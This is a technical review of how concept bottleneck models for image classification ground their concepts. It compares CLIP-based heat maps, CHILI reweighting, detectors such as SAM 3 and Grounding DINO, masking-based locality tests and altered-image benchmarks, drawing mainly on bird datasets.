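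Size explains some of this gap. If a mask extends one pixel too far on every side, a square object 100 pixels wide has an IoU of 0.96, and a part 10 pixels wide has an IoU of 0.69. But a one-pixel error would not bring the average down to 33%, so SAM 3 must often mark too much, too little or the wrong thing. Vocabulary is another limit, at least for older models. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) found that VLPart, a segmenter trained specifically on parts, gave roughly reasonable names only to the kinds of part in its training data.

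When a phrase includes an attribute, SAM 3 has more trouble judging whether the described object is present than locating it. One section of its benchmark pairs correct phrases with versions in which a word has changed, such as "red rose" for a pink rose. SAM 3's position score there was 72.0, above its average of 66.1 across all seven sections, but its presence correlation was 0.76, below its average of 0.82. People scored 84.4 and 0.95. According to Meta's *SAM 3* documentation, the presence token helps to separate pairs such as "a player in white" and "a player in red", but the benchmark results suggest that SAM 3 still confuses such pairs fairly often.

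Carion and colleagues partly solved this problem by replacing the presence score with the output of a separate language model that they had fine-tuned to check images against phrases. The correlation on attribute phrases rose to 0.91. A researcher who needs to know whether a tail is black can therefore get a more reliable answer by using a second model than by relying on the existence of a mask.

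Grounding DINO has a larger problem with attributes. According to *GUIDED* (2026), the FG-OVD benchmark adds written descriptions to objects with annotated parts and mixes in false descriptions. In the hardest set, the false descriptions differ from the true one by a single attribute. *SL-Ground* (2026) lists Grounding DINO's average precision, a score out of 100 for ranking correct boxes above wrong ones, as 62.5 on the easiest set and 17.0 on the hardest. Telling "black tail" from "brown tail" is closer to the hardest set. Grounding DINO scored higher on colours than on materials, patterns or transparency, but still only 41.4.

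Fine-tuning Grounding DINO on the benchmark's training data raised its average only from 33.5 to 34.0. *DSAA* (2026) gained 20.5 points by adding a component that strengthens attributes, without changing the detector's performance on ordinary object names. This suggests the original design finds the object named by the noun but gives too little weight to the adjective. A box for "black tail" may therefore mark any tail, or the whole bird.

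The choice of words also changes what a segmenter marks. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026) used SAM 3 on street scenes and found that "person" also selected people pictured on billboards, which "pedestrian" did not. SAM 3 gave small objects the lowest confidence scores. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 roughly doubled the number of boxes and improved accuracy most for small classes such as pedestrians and motorcycles. The system could discard many false masks with laser distance measurements, which a CBM for bird photographs doesn't have. In those photographs, a low threshold would find more beaks but also more false matches.

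Unfamiliar kinds of images also cause errors. Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3 performs poorly on specialised terms, such as medical ones, and on unusual image types, such as thermal images. Dabaja and Celik found that text prompts alone worked poorly on aerial photographs, and that drawing a box around one true example raised accuracy sharply. For a set of X-ray concepts, a few boxes drawn by a radiologist might therefore help more than careful wording.

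### What each map can say about a CBM

The decomposition fits CBMs that use the CLIP score itself as the concept score, like the one in *Language in a Bottle*, because its terms are the numbers the model added to get that score.

Text-image alignment does not suit the label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues, because that model's concept scores come from a separate ResNet. Grad-CAM on the ResNet is the better choice for that model.

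A patch-by-patch cosine map shows where CLIP's patch features resemble the concept's name. It can be a helpful first look, but it describes neither the concept's score nor a learned position. A CBM that uses the image embedding never computes these patch similarities.

A detector has no access to the CBM, so its mask for "black tail" is the same whatever the concept score depends on. Showing that mask beside the score therefore doesn't explain the score, though it may look like an explanation. The exception is a CBM that takes its concept scores from the detector or trains on the detector's boxes, and even then the score may depend on pixels outside the box. For example, SAM 3's presence score, which Dabaja and Celik use by itself to classify aerial scenes, depends on the entire image.

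A detector can replace the human annotator. In the toy example, a mask from SAM 3 would supply the concept region and the decomposition would supply the contributions. The tail accounts for 0.070 of the 0.146 in positive patch contributions, or 48%, which is the energy-based pointing game applied to a CLIP score. If a person or an instance-level label has already confirmed that the bird has a black tail, it is safer to prompt SAM 3 with "tail" and set the presence score to 1, as Carion and colleagues suggest for counting objects already known to be present. This avoids the model's weakness with attributes but not its weakness with parts, so a low percentage could still mean that the mask missed the tail.

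## How often text-image alignment gets presence and place wrong

CLIP scores are a poor guide to whether a part is visible in a photograph. In one direct test, photographs of a bird species in which the named part was not visible scored as high on average as those in which it was. Yet maps built from the same scores outline whole objects better than Grad-CAM does on the same kind of network. The errors tend to be systematic, and a CBM can classify well despite them.

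### Scores for parts that are not there

In the 2025 preprint of a study that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2026, Kazmierczak and colleagues tested whether a CLIP score depends on the concept being visible. They built triplets of a class, a part that its members normally have, and a second class without that part, such as tiger cat, tail and gondola. For that triplet, they compared the average CLIP score for "tail" on images of tiger cats with a visible tail, tiger cats with no visible tail, and gondolas. They used ten triplets from ImageNet, ten from CUB and nine from MonumAI, a set of 908 monument photographs labelled with features such as pointed arches. For each triplet, they drew random images ten times.

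| Dataset | Same class, concept present | Same class, concept absent | Other class, concept absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The scores are evidently cosine similarities multiplied by 100. The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the group without the concept had the higher average score, so random guessing would give 0.50.

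On ImageNet, scores were only 0.17 higher when the part was visible, but 4.36 lower when the image showed a class without that part. On CUB, visibility made no difference. The score for "tail" therefore mostly reflects whether the image shows a kind of animal that has a tail. A researcher who compared only different classes would miss this problem, because cats score higher for "tail" than gondolas.

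Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that their test is flawed because the images without the part include many more close-ups, which tend to raise CLIP scores. If a visible tail and a close-up each add 0.3 to the score, the two groups score the same even though the tail had an effect. Comparing photographs in which the animal is equally large would show whether the tail itself affects the score. Either way, a "tail" score that rises when the photographer steps closer detects tails poorly, which is a practical problem for anyone using a CBM.

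A second weakness of the CUB result is that the failure rate may partly measure errors by the detector, Grounding DINO. CUB has no part masks, so the researchers located its concepts with Grounding DINO's boxes and presumably counted a concept as absent when the detector returned no box. One triplet uses the concept "brown or grayish body" for whip-poor-wills, which are always roughly that colour, so a whip-poor-will counted as lacking it is probably a bird that the detector missed. The ImageNet result is better evidence because it uses part masks, although it comes from only ten triplets and repeated draws from the same triplet are not independent.

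*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* made a larger comparison on whole sets of concepts and also found CLIP unreliable, though its results differed greatly between datasets. The paper measured the precision and recall of labels from three models against reference labels for birds (CUB), celebrity faces (CelebA) and computer-drawn objects (Shapes3D). The third model, LLaVA, answers questions about images in words.

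| Labelling model | CUB, precision / recall | CelebA, precision / recall | Shapes3D, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

No model did well on all three datasets. Shapes3D has the simplest concepts, such as "red" and "sphere", but the worst labels, probably because its images look nothing like the photographs these models learned from. Grounding DINO often confuses attributes, so its 0.97 on CUB is surprising. Its results on faces, barely above 0.5, are more consistent with that weakness.

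### Reweighting the attention heads

Kazmierczak and colleagues designed CHILI to remove the hallucinated part of the score. It starts with the CLIP score split into contributions from each patch and attention head, then smooths each head's map with the median filter. The idea is that some heads respond to the concept itself and others to surroundings that suggest it.

CHILI tells them apart with training images for which it has a mask of the concept. It keeps the cells of a head's map that lie above the map's mean and computes their IoU with the mask. The weight of head h in layer l is then an average over these images:

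w(l,h) = average of [1 − exp(−α × IoU)]

α controls how quickly the weight w approaches 1 as the overlap grows. CHILI multiplies the head's map by w to get its object part, and by 1 − w to get its context part. Summing the object parts over all heads and patches gives a new concept score.

For example, with an invented α of 5, a head that usually overlaps the mask with an IoU of 0.40 gets a weight of 0.86, and a second head with an IoU of 0.05 gets 0.22. If they contribute 0.03 and 0.05 to the score for "black tail", the plain sum is 0.08 and the object score is 0.86 × 0.03 + 0.22 × 0.05 = 0.037. The weighting reduces the second head's share of the score from about 63% to about 30%.

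The researchers tested the new score on the presence task, using only images of the class that normally has the part. They measured the AUROC, which is the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The table below includes locate-then-correct, another, earlier method for finding the heads responsible for hallucination.

| Concept score | MonumAI | ImageNet | CUB |
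|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP score | 0.550 | 0.495 | 0.485 |
| Locate-then-correct | 0.555 | 0.566 | 0.532 |
| CHILI's object score | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.533 |

Even at the best of these figures, 0.596, the score ranks about four pairs in ten in the wrong order. On CUB, CHILI beats the earlier method by 0.001. The object score is a better detector than the plain score, significantly so according to Kazmierczak and colleagues, but it is still far too weak for a user to rely on it to determine whether a tail is in the picture.

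The design of the weights probably explains much of this. Each head has one weight, which stays the same for every image. A head that usually finds tails keeps its high weight when the tail is out of the frame, and whatever it responds to instead, perhaps a wing, still counts towards "tail". The weights are also based only on images that contain the concept, so a head that stops responding when the tail is missing gets no higher weight than one that keeps responding.

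The part that the median filter removes, which should contain the register tokens, scored 0.548, 0.495 and 0.487 when used alone, almost the same as the plain CLIP score. Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that the registers hold hallucination-prone information with no fixed location. That may be true, but any two scores close to chance will look alike in this test, whatever information they contain.

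### Maps of objects and maps of parts

CHILI's maps did much better than its scores. Kazmierczak and colleagues compared several maps with outlines in ImageNet photographs, first using the name of the whole object and then the names of its parts. All figures are percentages.

| Map | Whole object, pixel accuracy | Whole object, mean IoU | Parts, pixel accuracy | Parts, mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
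| Raw attention | 65.7 | 43.8 | not reported | not reported |
| Grad-CAM | 70.3 | 44.5 | not reported | not reported |
| Plain decomposition | 76.8 | 57.1 | 70.9 | 46.2 |
| CHILI | 78.8 | 60.2 | 71.8 | 47.7 |

CHILI leads Grad-CAM by 15.7 points in mean IoU and 8.5 points in pixel accuracy, but the preprint's text mistakenly reports the 8.5 points as the gap in mean IoU. It also reports the 19.6-point IoU gap for another method, attention rollout, as a gap in average precision.

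CHILI used masks from the training images to set its weights, an advantage Grad-CAM did not have. The plain decomposition used no masks, so it is a fairer comparison, and it still scores 12.6 points higher than Grad-CAM. The study tested only vision transformers, so it provides little evidence about a CBM built on a ResNet with global average pooling, where Grad-CAM is exact for each cell.

The reweighting itself added 3.1 points for whole objects. The plain decomposition scored 2.6 points higher here than in Gandelsman and colleagues' earlier test, although Grad-CAM scored the same in both. Details of the set-up may therefore matter nearly as much as the reweighting.

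For parts, the gain was 1.6 points, but the study reports no Grad-CAM result. It therefore does not show that text-based maps find parts better than Grad-CAM does, which is the comparison that matters most for a CBM. The study also reports no raw attention result for parts, although the researchers name raw attention as a natural baseline. Without that result, readers cannot tell how much of the 46.2% comes from marking the main object regardless of which part the text names.

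*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It projects the patch features of CLIP's ResNet-50 into a learned concept space and maps two concepts for the indigo bunting, a small blue bird. The map for "a blue-gray body" pointed to the bird with 96.7% accuracy, while the map for "a red face" barely aligned with it.

This was an easy test. The body makes up most of a bird, so a map that only locates the bird will nearly always hit it. The second concept, a red face, is a feature indigo buntings don't have, rather than one that is hidden in the image. The example shows that a patch-based map can separate a concept that fits the species from one that does not, but not that it can locate a beak or detect when a beak is out of view.

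### How the map can be right and the total wrong

A map can outline an object well even when the sum of its values is barely useful for telling whether a part is there. For example, suppose a vision transformer divides each photograph into 256 patches, and every patch contributes a little to the score for "black tail".

| Photograph | Tail | Rest of the bird | Background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
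| Whole bird | 10 × 0.0030 = 0.030 | 50 × 0.0020 = 0.100 | 196 × 0.0001 = 0.020 | 0.150 |
| Close-up without the tail | none | 75 × 0.0020 = 0.150 | 181 × 0.0001 = 0.018 | 0.168 |

In the first photograph, the map correctly peaks at the tail, but the tail patches supply only a fifth of the total. The second photograph has no tail, yet its total is higher because the rest of the bird fills more of the frame. The quality of a map depends on differences between patches within one photograph. A presence test compares totals across photographs, so anything that raises many patches slightly can outweigh a few patches that match the name well.

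The two tests also differ in difficulty. The segmentation test used images that contain the named object, so the correct map was never blank. Its best results were for whole objects, which even raw attention locates fairly well without using the text. The presence test was about parts and held the class fixed, so recognising the main object did not help.

Using the strongest patch as the concept score, instead of the total, would get the invented pair right, because 0.0030 is more than 0.0020. But a single bright register token could make the score wrong, and Kazmierczak and colleagues did not test this kind of score.

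A good map paired with a bad score can mislead someone reading an explanation. CHILI's explanations list the five concepts that mattered most for the prediction and show the object map of each. If "long tail" is on the list only because of the species, its map may still show a neat bright patch on the bird, because reweighting favours heads whose maps usually fit the masks. A viewer then has less reason to doubt that the tail is there.

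### Errors that come from the background

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, in *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), measured how often CLIP misnames an object because of its surroundings. Their method first sorts the patch tokens of an image into clusters of similar patches, such as bird, water and sky. It then hides one cluster at a time by blocking all attention to its patches, in every layer, and records how far the CLIP score falls. If the full score is s and the score without cluster k is sₖ, the cluster's share is

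wₖ = (s − sₖ) / Σⱼ (s − sⱼ)

If hiding the bird lowers the score by 0.06, hiding the water by 0.03 and hiding the sky by 0.01, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each patch gets its cluster's share, and these values form the map.

Unlike the decomposition, this method includes indirect effects, because the network recomputes every layer without the hidden patches. It also leaves the pixels unchanged. But it is coarse, with seven clusters per image in the published illustrations, so a bird's tail will often share a cluster with its back.

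To test the maps, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels with noise in 100 steps, until about half the image was gone, and measured the area under CLIP's accuracy curve. A lower area means the map had found pixels that mattered. On ImageNet, the area was 0.18 for cluster masking, 0.25 for the best earlier method, 0.34 for Grad-CAM and 0.38 for raw attention. Cluster masking's lead is not surprising, because it ranks regions by hiding them and the test also hides regions. The more informative result is that Grad-CAM did only slightly better than raw attention, which ignores the text. This fits Grad-CAM's known problems with vision transformers.

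Agarwal and colleagues then looked at images that CLIP had misnamed. For each image, they made a map for the wrong name and compared it with an automatically generated outline of the object. They counted a background error if the map overlapped the background more than the object. Background errors made up 9.1% of the errors on ImageNet and 6.7% on CounterAnimals, a set of animal photographs meant to test the effect of unusual surroundings. Confusions between similar-looking classes, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang, made up 46.6% on ImageNet and 60.4% on CounterAnimals.

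The researchers used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of scene each, which gave 33,000 images. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 24 percentage points compared with the original photographs, and background errors rose to 15.6% of all errors. The researchers then flipped, rotated, cropped and resized the objects, and tested 18 versions of CLIP and similar models.

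Making the object smaller reduced accuracy the most. Background errors then made up 28.4% to 50.7% of all errors, depending on the model, and were more common than confusions between similar classes for 14 of the 18 models. Patch size seems to matter. For two models trained on the same data, the share of background errors was 50.7% with patches 32 pixels wide and 30.5% with 16-pixel patches. Some of the errors may come from the editing itself, since an artificial scene can look unlike any real photograph.

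The low shares for ordinary photographs don't show that concept scores rarely come from the wrong place, because they count only wrong answers based on the background. They leave out correct answers based on the background, such as Agarwal and colleagues' example of a water ouzel that CLIP named from the surrounding water. They also leave out evidence from the wrong part of the object. If CLIP infers a black tail from the bird's head, this analysis would treat that as evidence from the object. The results for small objects are more worrying because beaks and tails are small too, although the test shrank whole objects, not their parts.

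### Why accurate classification does not reveal the errors

When Kazmierczak and colleagues built CBMs with CHILI's object scores instead of plain CLIP scores, accuracy fell only slightly, from 65.05% to 64.90% on CUB, from 74.67% to 74.34% on MonumAI and from 73.55% to 72.80% on ImageNet. They interpret the tiny loss on CUB as a sign that the object itself dominates the decision there. However, the object score may still contain most of the context, which would fit its AUROC of 0.533. Accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations, because a CBM can classify well from scores that have little to do with the concepts they are named after.

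In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) took a trained network, added a layer of meaningless concepts made from random numbers, and trained only the final layer that predicts the class. As they added more random concepts, accuracy approached that of the network with no concept layer. CBMs with named concepts were only slightly more accurate than CBMs with the same number of random concepts. The result held on CUB and three other datasets.

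The reason is simple algebra. Suppose the network describes an image with two features, a₁ and a₂, and the two random concepts are

c₁ = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂

c₂ = 0.8a₁ − 0.6a₂

Someone could name c₁ and c₂ "black tail" and "hooked beak", but the names would be arbitrary. The final layer can still recover the features, because 0.6c₁ + 0.8c₂ = a₁ and 0.8c₁ − 0.6c₂ = a₂. It can then classify as if the concept layer were not there. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if the features vary in only m independent directions, m random concepts are almost certainly enough to recover them exactly. Trained networks often use far fewer directions than they have features, so a fairly short list of concepts may be enough.

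To measure the concepts directly, they used Elements, a dataset of drawn shapes, such as a red striped square, whose true concepts are known. They trained CBMs on concept labels from different sources, then classified the images both with a final layer trained on the model's own concept scores and with the correct rule for turning a shape, colour and texture into a class.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained final layer | Class accuracy, correct rule |
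|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

All four models look almost perfect with a trained final layer. With the correct rule instead, the model trained on CLIP's labels gets about half the classes right, and the one trained on Grounding DINO's labels does little better than guessing (0.03). Grounding DINO often failed to detect the concepts at all. The model trained on its labels still has a concept accuracy of 0.85, probably because most concepts are absent from any one image, so a model that nearly always answers "absent" is usually right. Drawings on a white background are very different from the images CLIP and Grounding DINO learned from, so these error rates should not be applied to bird photographs.

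The first row shows that wrong labels do not always do harm. What matters is whether the errors follow a pattern. For a linear concept layer, Schmalwasser and colleagues show that training on the substitute labels gives the right concept if

E[(c̃(x) − c(x)) × fⱼ(x)] = 0 for every feature j.

Here c̃ is the label from the image-text model, c is the true label, fⱼ is a feature of the frozen network, and E is the average over images. Suppose the image-text model labels every picture of water "boat". The error is 1 for each picture of water without a boat, and it always occurs with the network's water feature. The average is then above zero, and training gives water too much weight in the score for "boat". Wrong labels about whether a boat is present therefore make the CBM wrong about where the boat is, because its evidence region now includes the water.

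Random flips are less harmful, because most boats keep the label and most other pictures stay without it. They don't strictly satisfy the condition, since a flip can only remove the label from a boat or add it to something else, so the errors still depend on the true label. But as long as fewer than half of the labels flip, the errors weaken what the model learns without making it learn something else.

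For the first 50 concepts in CUB, the researchers found that the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all correlated statistically significantly with the features of a ResNet-18. Randomly flipping 40% of the labels produced no such pattern. Some of the correlation could come from the reference labels, which also have systematic errors, for example when a bird's pose hides a part.

The strength of the correlation is not enough for choosing a labelling model. On Elements, the correlation was lowest, and therefore best by this criterion, for Grounding DINO (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), but the CBM trained on Grounding DINO's labels did worst with the correct rule. The differences in correlation are small, and the number of errors matters as well as their pattern.

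Concepts learned from correct labels on a different set of images can also fail. When Schmalwasser and colleagues trained concepts on abstract patterns and applied them to Elements, concept accuracy fell from 98% on the patterns to 77% on the new images. Class accuracy with the correct rule was only 21%, while a trained final layer again reached 100%. They found that concepts deteriorate more when a simple classifier can more easily tell the two sets of images apart, which provides a warning sign without concept labels for the new images. On Elements, the correlation was above 0.9.

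With photographs, too, a model can classify well while predicting concepts poorly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compared a label-free CBM on CUB with one trained on human labels, using the same 112 concept names for both. They classified the birds about equally well, with F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.69 respectively. On the paper's measure of concept accuracy, the label-free CBM scored only 0.25, while the one trained on human labels scored 0.91.

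Even a model that read every concept correctly might not classify species so accurately. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers directly on the CUB workers' yes-or-no labels for each photograph, and the best one reached only 37.5% accuracy. A CBM could do better using the concepts alone, because the labels are noisy and leave out the degrees of colour and shape visible in an image. But a CBM that does much better may well be getting some of its information from parts of the photograph that its concepts do not cover.

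## Whether concept scores change when the concept's region is hidden

If a heat map for "black tail" covers the whole bird, either the map or the model may be wrong. Hiding part of the photograph avoids this ambiguity because it tests the model without a map. A researcher covers the tail, runs the same CBM again and compares the "black tail" scores before and after. As a control, the researcher also covers an unrelated part, such as the head. If the score falls from 0.90 to 0.85 without the tail but to 0.40 without the head, the model relies mostly on the head.

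On CUB, hiding the part a concept names changes the concept's score only slightly more than hiding a different part does. The likely causes are concepts that occur together, labels copied from the species, features that cover most of the image, and backgrounds that were not varied during training.

### Three measures of locality

A concept score is local if it depends only on pixels in the concept's region. Raman and colleagues measure locality in three ways. Let gⱼ(x) be the score, between 0 and 1, for concept j on image x, and let k be the number of concepts.

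Locality leakage is the largest change in the score that anyone can cause from outside the region:

leakage = (1/k) Σⱼ max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|

Here x′ can be any image that matches x inside the region of concept j. The researchers search for x′ by adjusting the pixels outside that region step by step, each time in the direction that changes the score most.

Locality intervention uses the same formula, but x′ must be a real image from the dataset with the same label for concept j. This keeps the images natural but doesn't keep the region fixed, so the measure also picks up ordinary mistakes, such as a black tail that the model missed in one photograph.

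Locality masking covers one region at a time. If M(x, j) is the image with the region of concept j covered, then

relevant masking = (1/k) Σⱼ |gⱼ(M(x, j)) − gⱼ(x)|

irrelevant masking = (1/k) Σⱼ averageⱼ′ |gⱼ(M(x, j′)) − gⱼ(x)|

The inner average covers the concepts j′ whose regions do not overlap the region of j. A well-grounded model should have a high relevant figure and a low irrelevant one. For the single score in the opening example, the relevant figure is 0.05 and the irrelevant figure is 0.50.

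The researchers tested leakage on simple drawings with one to eight positions, each containing a triangle or a square. They chose each shape independently, so one shape gave no information about another. Networks with three to seven layers all learned the concepts perfectly, but leakage was at least 0.4 in every case and above 0.9 with seven layers. Neither weight decay nor adversarial training could reduce leakage below about 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

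High leakage shows that a deliberate change outside the concept's region can alter the score, but not that the model normally relies on other regions. The seven-layer network had a leakage of 1.000, but in the same table its relevant masking figure is 0.500 and its irrelevant masking figure is only 0.052. It is unclear how the researchers obtained these two masking figures, because according to the caption they skipped masking on the drawings. Even the patch-based CBM of Saralajew and colleagues could fail the leakage test. Its score is the maximum over all patches, so painting a black tail on the sky could raise the score for "black tail".

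Locality intervention depended on how varied the training data was. It fell to 0.06 on the drawings and to 0.14 on both CUB and COCO (a collection of photographs of everyday scenes) when the training set contained half of the available concept combinations.

### Hiding the right part and the wrong part

For the masking test on CUB, Raman and colleagues hid each part by blacking out the pixels around its keypoint, up to a distance of 30% of the image width, except those closer to another part. On COCO, where the concepts were ten kinds of object, they blacked out the object's bounding box. Besides ordinary and label-free CBMs, they tested the concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, and the probabilistic CBM, which also models uncertainty about that vector.

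| Dataset | Model | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Ordinary CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Ordinary CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | Probabilistic CBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, hiding the right region changed every model's concept scores about as much as hiding a different one. On COCO, hiding the right object changed the ordinary CBM's scores about one and a half times as much as hiding a different one. COCO's labels describe individual images, which may explain part of the difference between the datasets, but its concepts are also whole objects, which are easier to separate than parts of a bird.

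The CUB results don't support the researchers' view that CEMs and probabilistic CBMs are promising because their scores change less when an irrelevant region is hidden. A small change for irrelevant regions is a good sign only if the change for relevant regions stays large, and a score that moves by 0.008 when the concept's own region is hidden barely depends on seeing that region.

The averages may understate the effect of hiding the right part, because they include absent concepts. Most of the 112 concepts are absent from any given bird, and a score near zero for "red tail" is unlikely to change much when the tail is hidden. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the test on only the tail concepts that the model had predicted with at least 75% confidence. They also let the mask cover neighbouring parts. Larger masks changed the scores more, but even the largest did not change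 these confident predictions much. A deletion test by Jeon and colleagues also found that label-free CBMs respond weakly when the concept's region is removed.

A model can use the tail and still give nearly the same score when the tail is hidden. Suppose its score for "black tail" is the larger of two signals, 0.90 from the tail and 0.88 from the head. Hiding the tail lowers the score only to 0.88, and hiding the head leaves it at 0.90, so neither mask seems to matter even though the model uses both regions. A stable score therefore shows only that the model does not need the tail. This is still a problem for the explanation, because the model would also give "black tail" a high score when the tail is out of view.

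The masking formulas also treat a rise in the score the same as a fall. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2025) masked the relevant regions in a photograph of a green violetear, a hummingbird, and the scores of several affected concepts rose. Two of the four concept predictions they display became wrong, but the CBM still named the species correctly. This is only one photograph, but a measure that ignored direction would have counted those rises as a sign of good grounding.

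### Black patches and altered birds

Covering part of a bird with a black circle makes the image unnatural, so the network may react to the patch itself. A black patch over a tail may also look like a black tail. The irrelevant mask is a partial control for the first problem, since it is just as unnatural. For the second, Raman and colleagues repeated the CUB test with a mask that replaced each pixel with its average colour over the training images. The pattern was similar with both fills. Hiding the belly affected scores for the back and forehead about as much as scores for the belly. The black colour therefore doesn't explain the result, though a patch of average colour is unnatural too.

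Changing the part works better than hiding it because it leaves no hole in the image. For *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 realistic pictures of birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. Given such a request, image generators often draw an ordinary blue jay. To prevent this, the researchers generated two pictures together from the same random noise, one of the blue jay and one of a bird with a yellow crown. They averaged the two denoising predictions wherever these were similar, averaging less as generation went on, and then discarded the second picture. A question-answering model and human checkers filtered the results.

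The researchers then checked whether CBMs trained on CUB detected the new attribute and stopped predicting the old one.

| Who or what labelled the altered birds | Detected the new attribute | Still reported the removed attribute |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% |
| Independent CBM, class-level labels | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Joint CBM, class-level labels | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Independent CBM, instance-level labels | 32.8% | 26.4% |
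| CEM | 45.7% | 12.8% |

The two CBMs trained on class-level labels predicted the removed attribute more often than the visible one. In the blue jay example, the CBM returned exactly the list of concepts for an ordinary blue jay. This is strong evidence that these models infer concepts from the species, because little about the bird changed except the named part.

Bader and colleagues also emphasise that every CBM detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. This comparison is less informative because most concepts are absent from most birds, so a model will often predict "absent" when it is uncertain. A CBM with a separate network for each concept detected the new attribute in only 0.39% of cases and never predicted the removed one, evidently because it predicted "absent" almost every time. Other features of the generated images may also have caused errors. The researchers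 compared these images with real CUB photographs, but generated birds with no altered attribute would have been a closer control.

CLIP had the same problem to a lesser degree. When the ViT-L/14 version had to choose the best description of a part from all the options for that part or "none", it chose the new attribute 45.5% of the time but still chose the removed one 26.8% of the time. Guessing would have chosen each 9.3% of the time.

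### Concepts that occur together

If black tails nearly always occur with black wings, a model can predict the tail from the wing. Theorem 6.1 of Raman and colleagues describes when such a shortcut is accurate. Suppose a model already predicts some concepts perfectly, and s rules link them to another concept, each of the form "if the wing is black, the tail is black". Each rule applies to at least a fraction β of the images and is right at least a fraction 1 − α of the time when it applies. Then there is a predictor that uses only the known concepts and has

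error ≤ α + (1 − β)^s.

The predictor checks the rules in order, uses the first one that applies, and predicts "absent" if none does. With α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and s = 10, the rule it uses is wrong at most 5% of the time, and the chance that no rule applies is at most 0.7¹⁰ = 0.028. Its total error rate is therefore at most 0.05 + 0.028 = 0.078, or about 8%, even though it never uses the concept region.

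However, the proof multiplies probabilities as if the rules applied independently of each other, and the theorem doesn't state this as a condition. If all ten rules apply to the same 30% of images, the predictor answers "absent" for the other 70%. If the concept is present in half of those, the total error is about 0.365, far above the bound.

If the rules were independent, the example would be almost trivial. Any two rules would both apply to 9% of the images, and if they gave opposite answers, one of them would be wrong on each of those images. But each rule can be wrong on only 5% of the 30% of images it applies to, or 1.5% of all images, so all ten rules must give the same answer. Together they cover 97% of the images, so the concept must have the same value in more than four-fifths of them. A model could do well by always giving that answer.

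A simpler argument supports the same conclusion without these problems. If two concepts agree in 95% of images, a model can use one in place of the other and be wrong in only 5% of them. A model won't necessarily learn this shortcut during training, but the playing-card experiment of Furby and colleagues suggests that it can, at least when the concepts always appear together.

### Labels copied from the species

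Class-level labels create a perfect shortcut of this kind, because the species determines all 112 concepts. These labels agree with the workers' labels for individual photographs 82% of the time, but the many concepts that both mark as absent raise this figure. For 17 attributes, Bader and colleagues found that workers had marked the attribute as present in only 57.5% of the photographs whose species label marks it as present.

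At 82% agreement, a typical photograph differs from its species' list on about 20 of the 112 concepts. In the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, a joint CBM trained on class-level labels differed from the list on only about 6, and a model that checked each part would probably differ on more.

A fully grounded model cannot fit these labels perfectly when parts are hidden. Suppose the tail is out of view in one of every five photographs of a black-tailed species, but all of them are labelled "black tail". A model that looks only at tails has no evidence for the label in a fifth of the photographs. A model that recognises the species can get them all right, so training favours it.

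Instance-level labels reduce this pressure but don't remove it. In the same audit, a joint CBM trained on instance-level labels matched 80.0% of them on new photographs, but 84.1% of the class-level labels, which it had never seen. The model may have averaged out the workers' mistakes or learned what is typical of each species, since either would produce this result.

### Backgrounds that nobody varied

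Concept labels also give no information about the background. If most photographs of boats show water, water can count as evidence for a boat. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, tested how strongly this affects concepts found inside already trained networks.

The researchers use "concept embedding" to mean a vector that separates the cells of a feature map that show a concept from the cells that don't. Multiplying this vector with the features at each cell gives a map of the concept. They trained these vectors on images with outlined objects, using seven networks and two datasets with 20 and 50 concepts. They then cut objects out of test images, pasted them onto new backgrounds, and measured how the IoU on each type of background differed from the IoU on random backgrounds.

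For boats, the IoU was 37.9% lower in engine rooms and 21.1% higher on open land. For cats, it was 8.4% higher indoors. For potted plants, it was 16.5% lower in gardens, though unlabelled plants in the new background may explain part of that drop.

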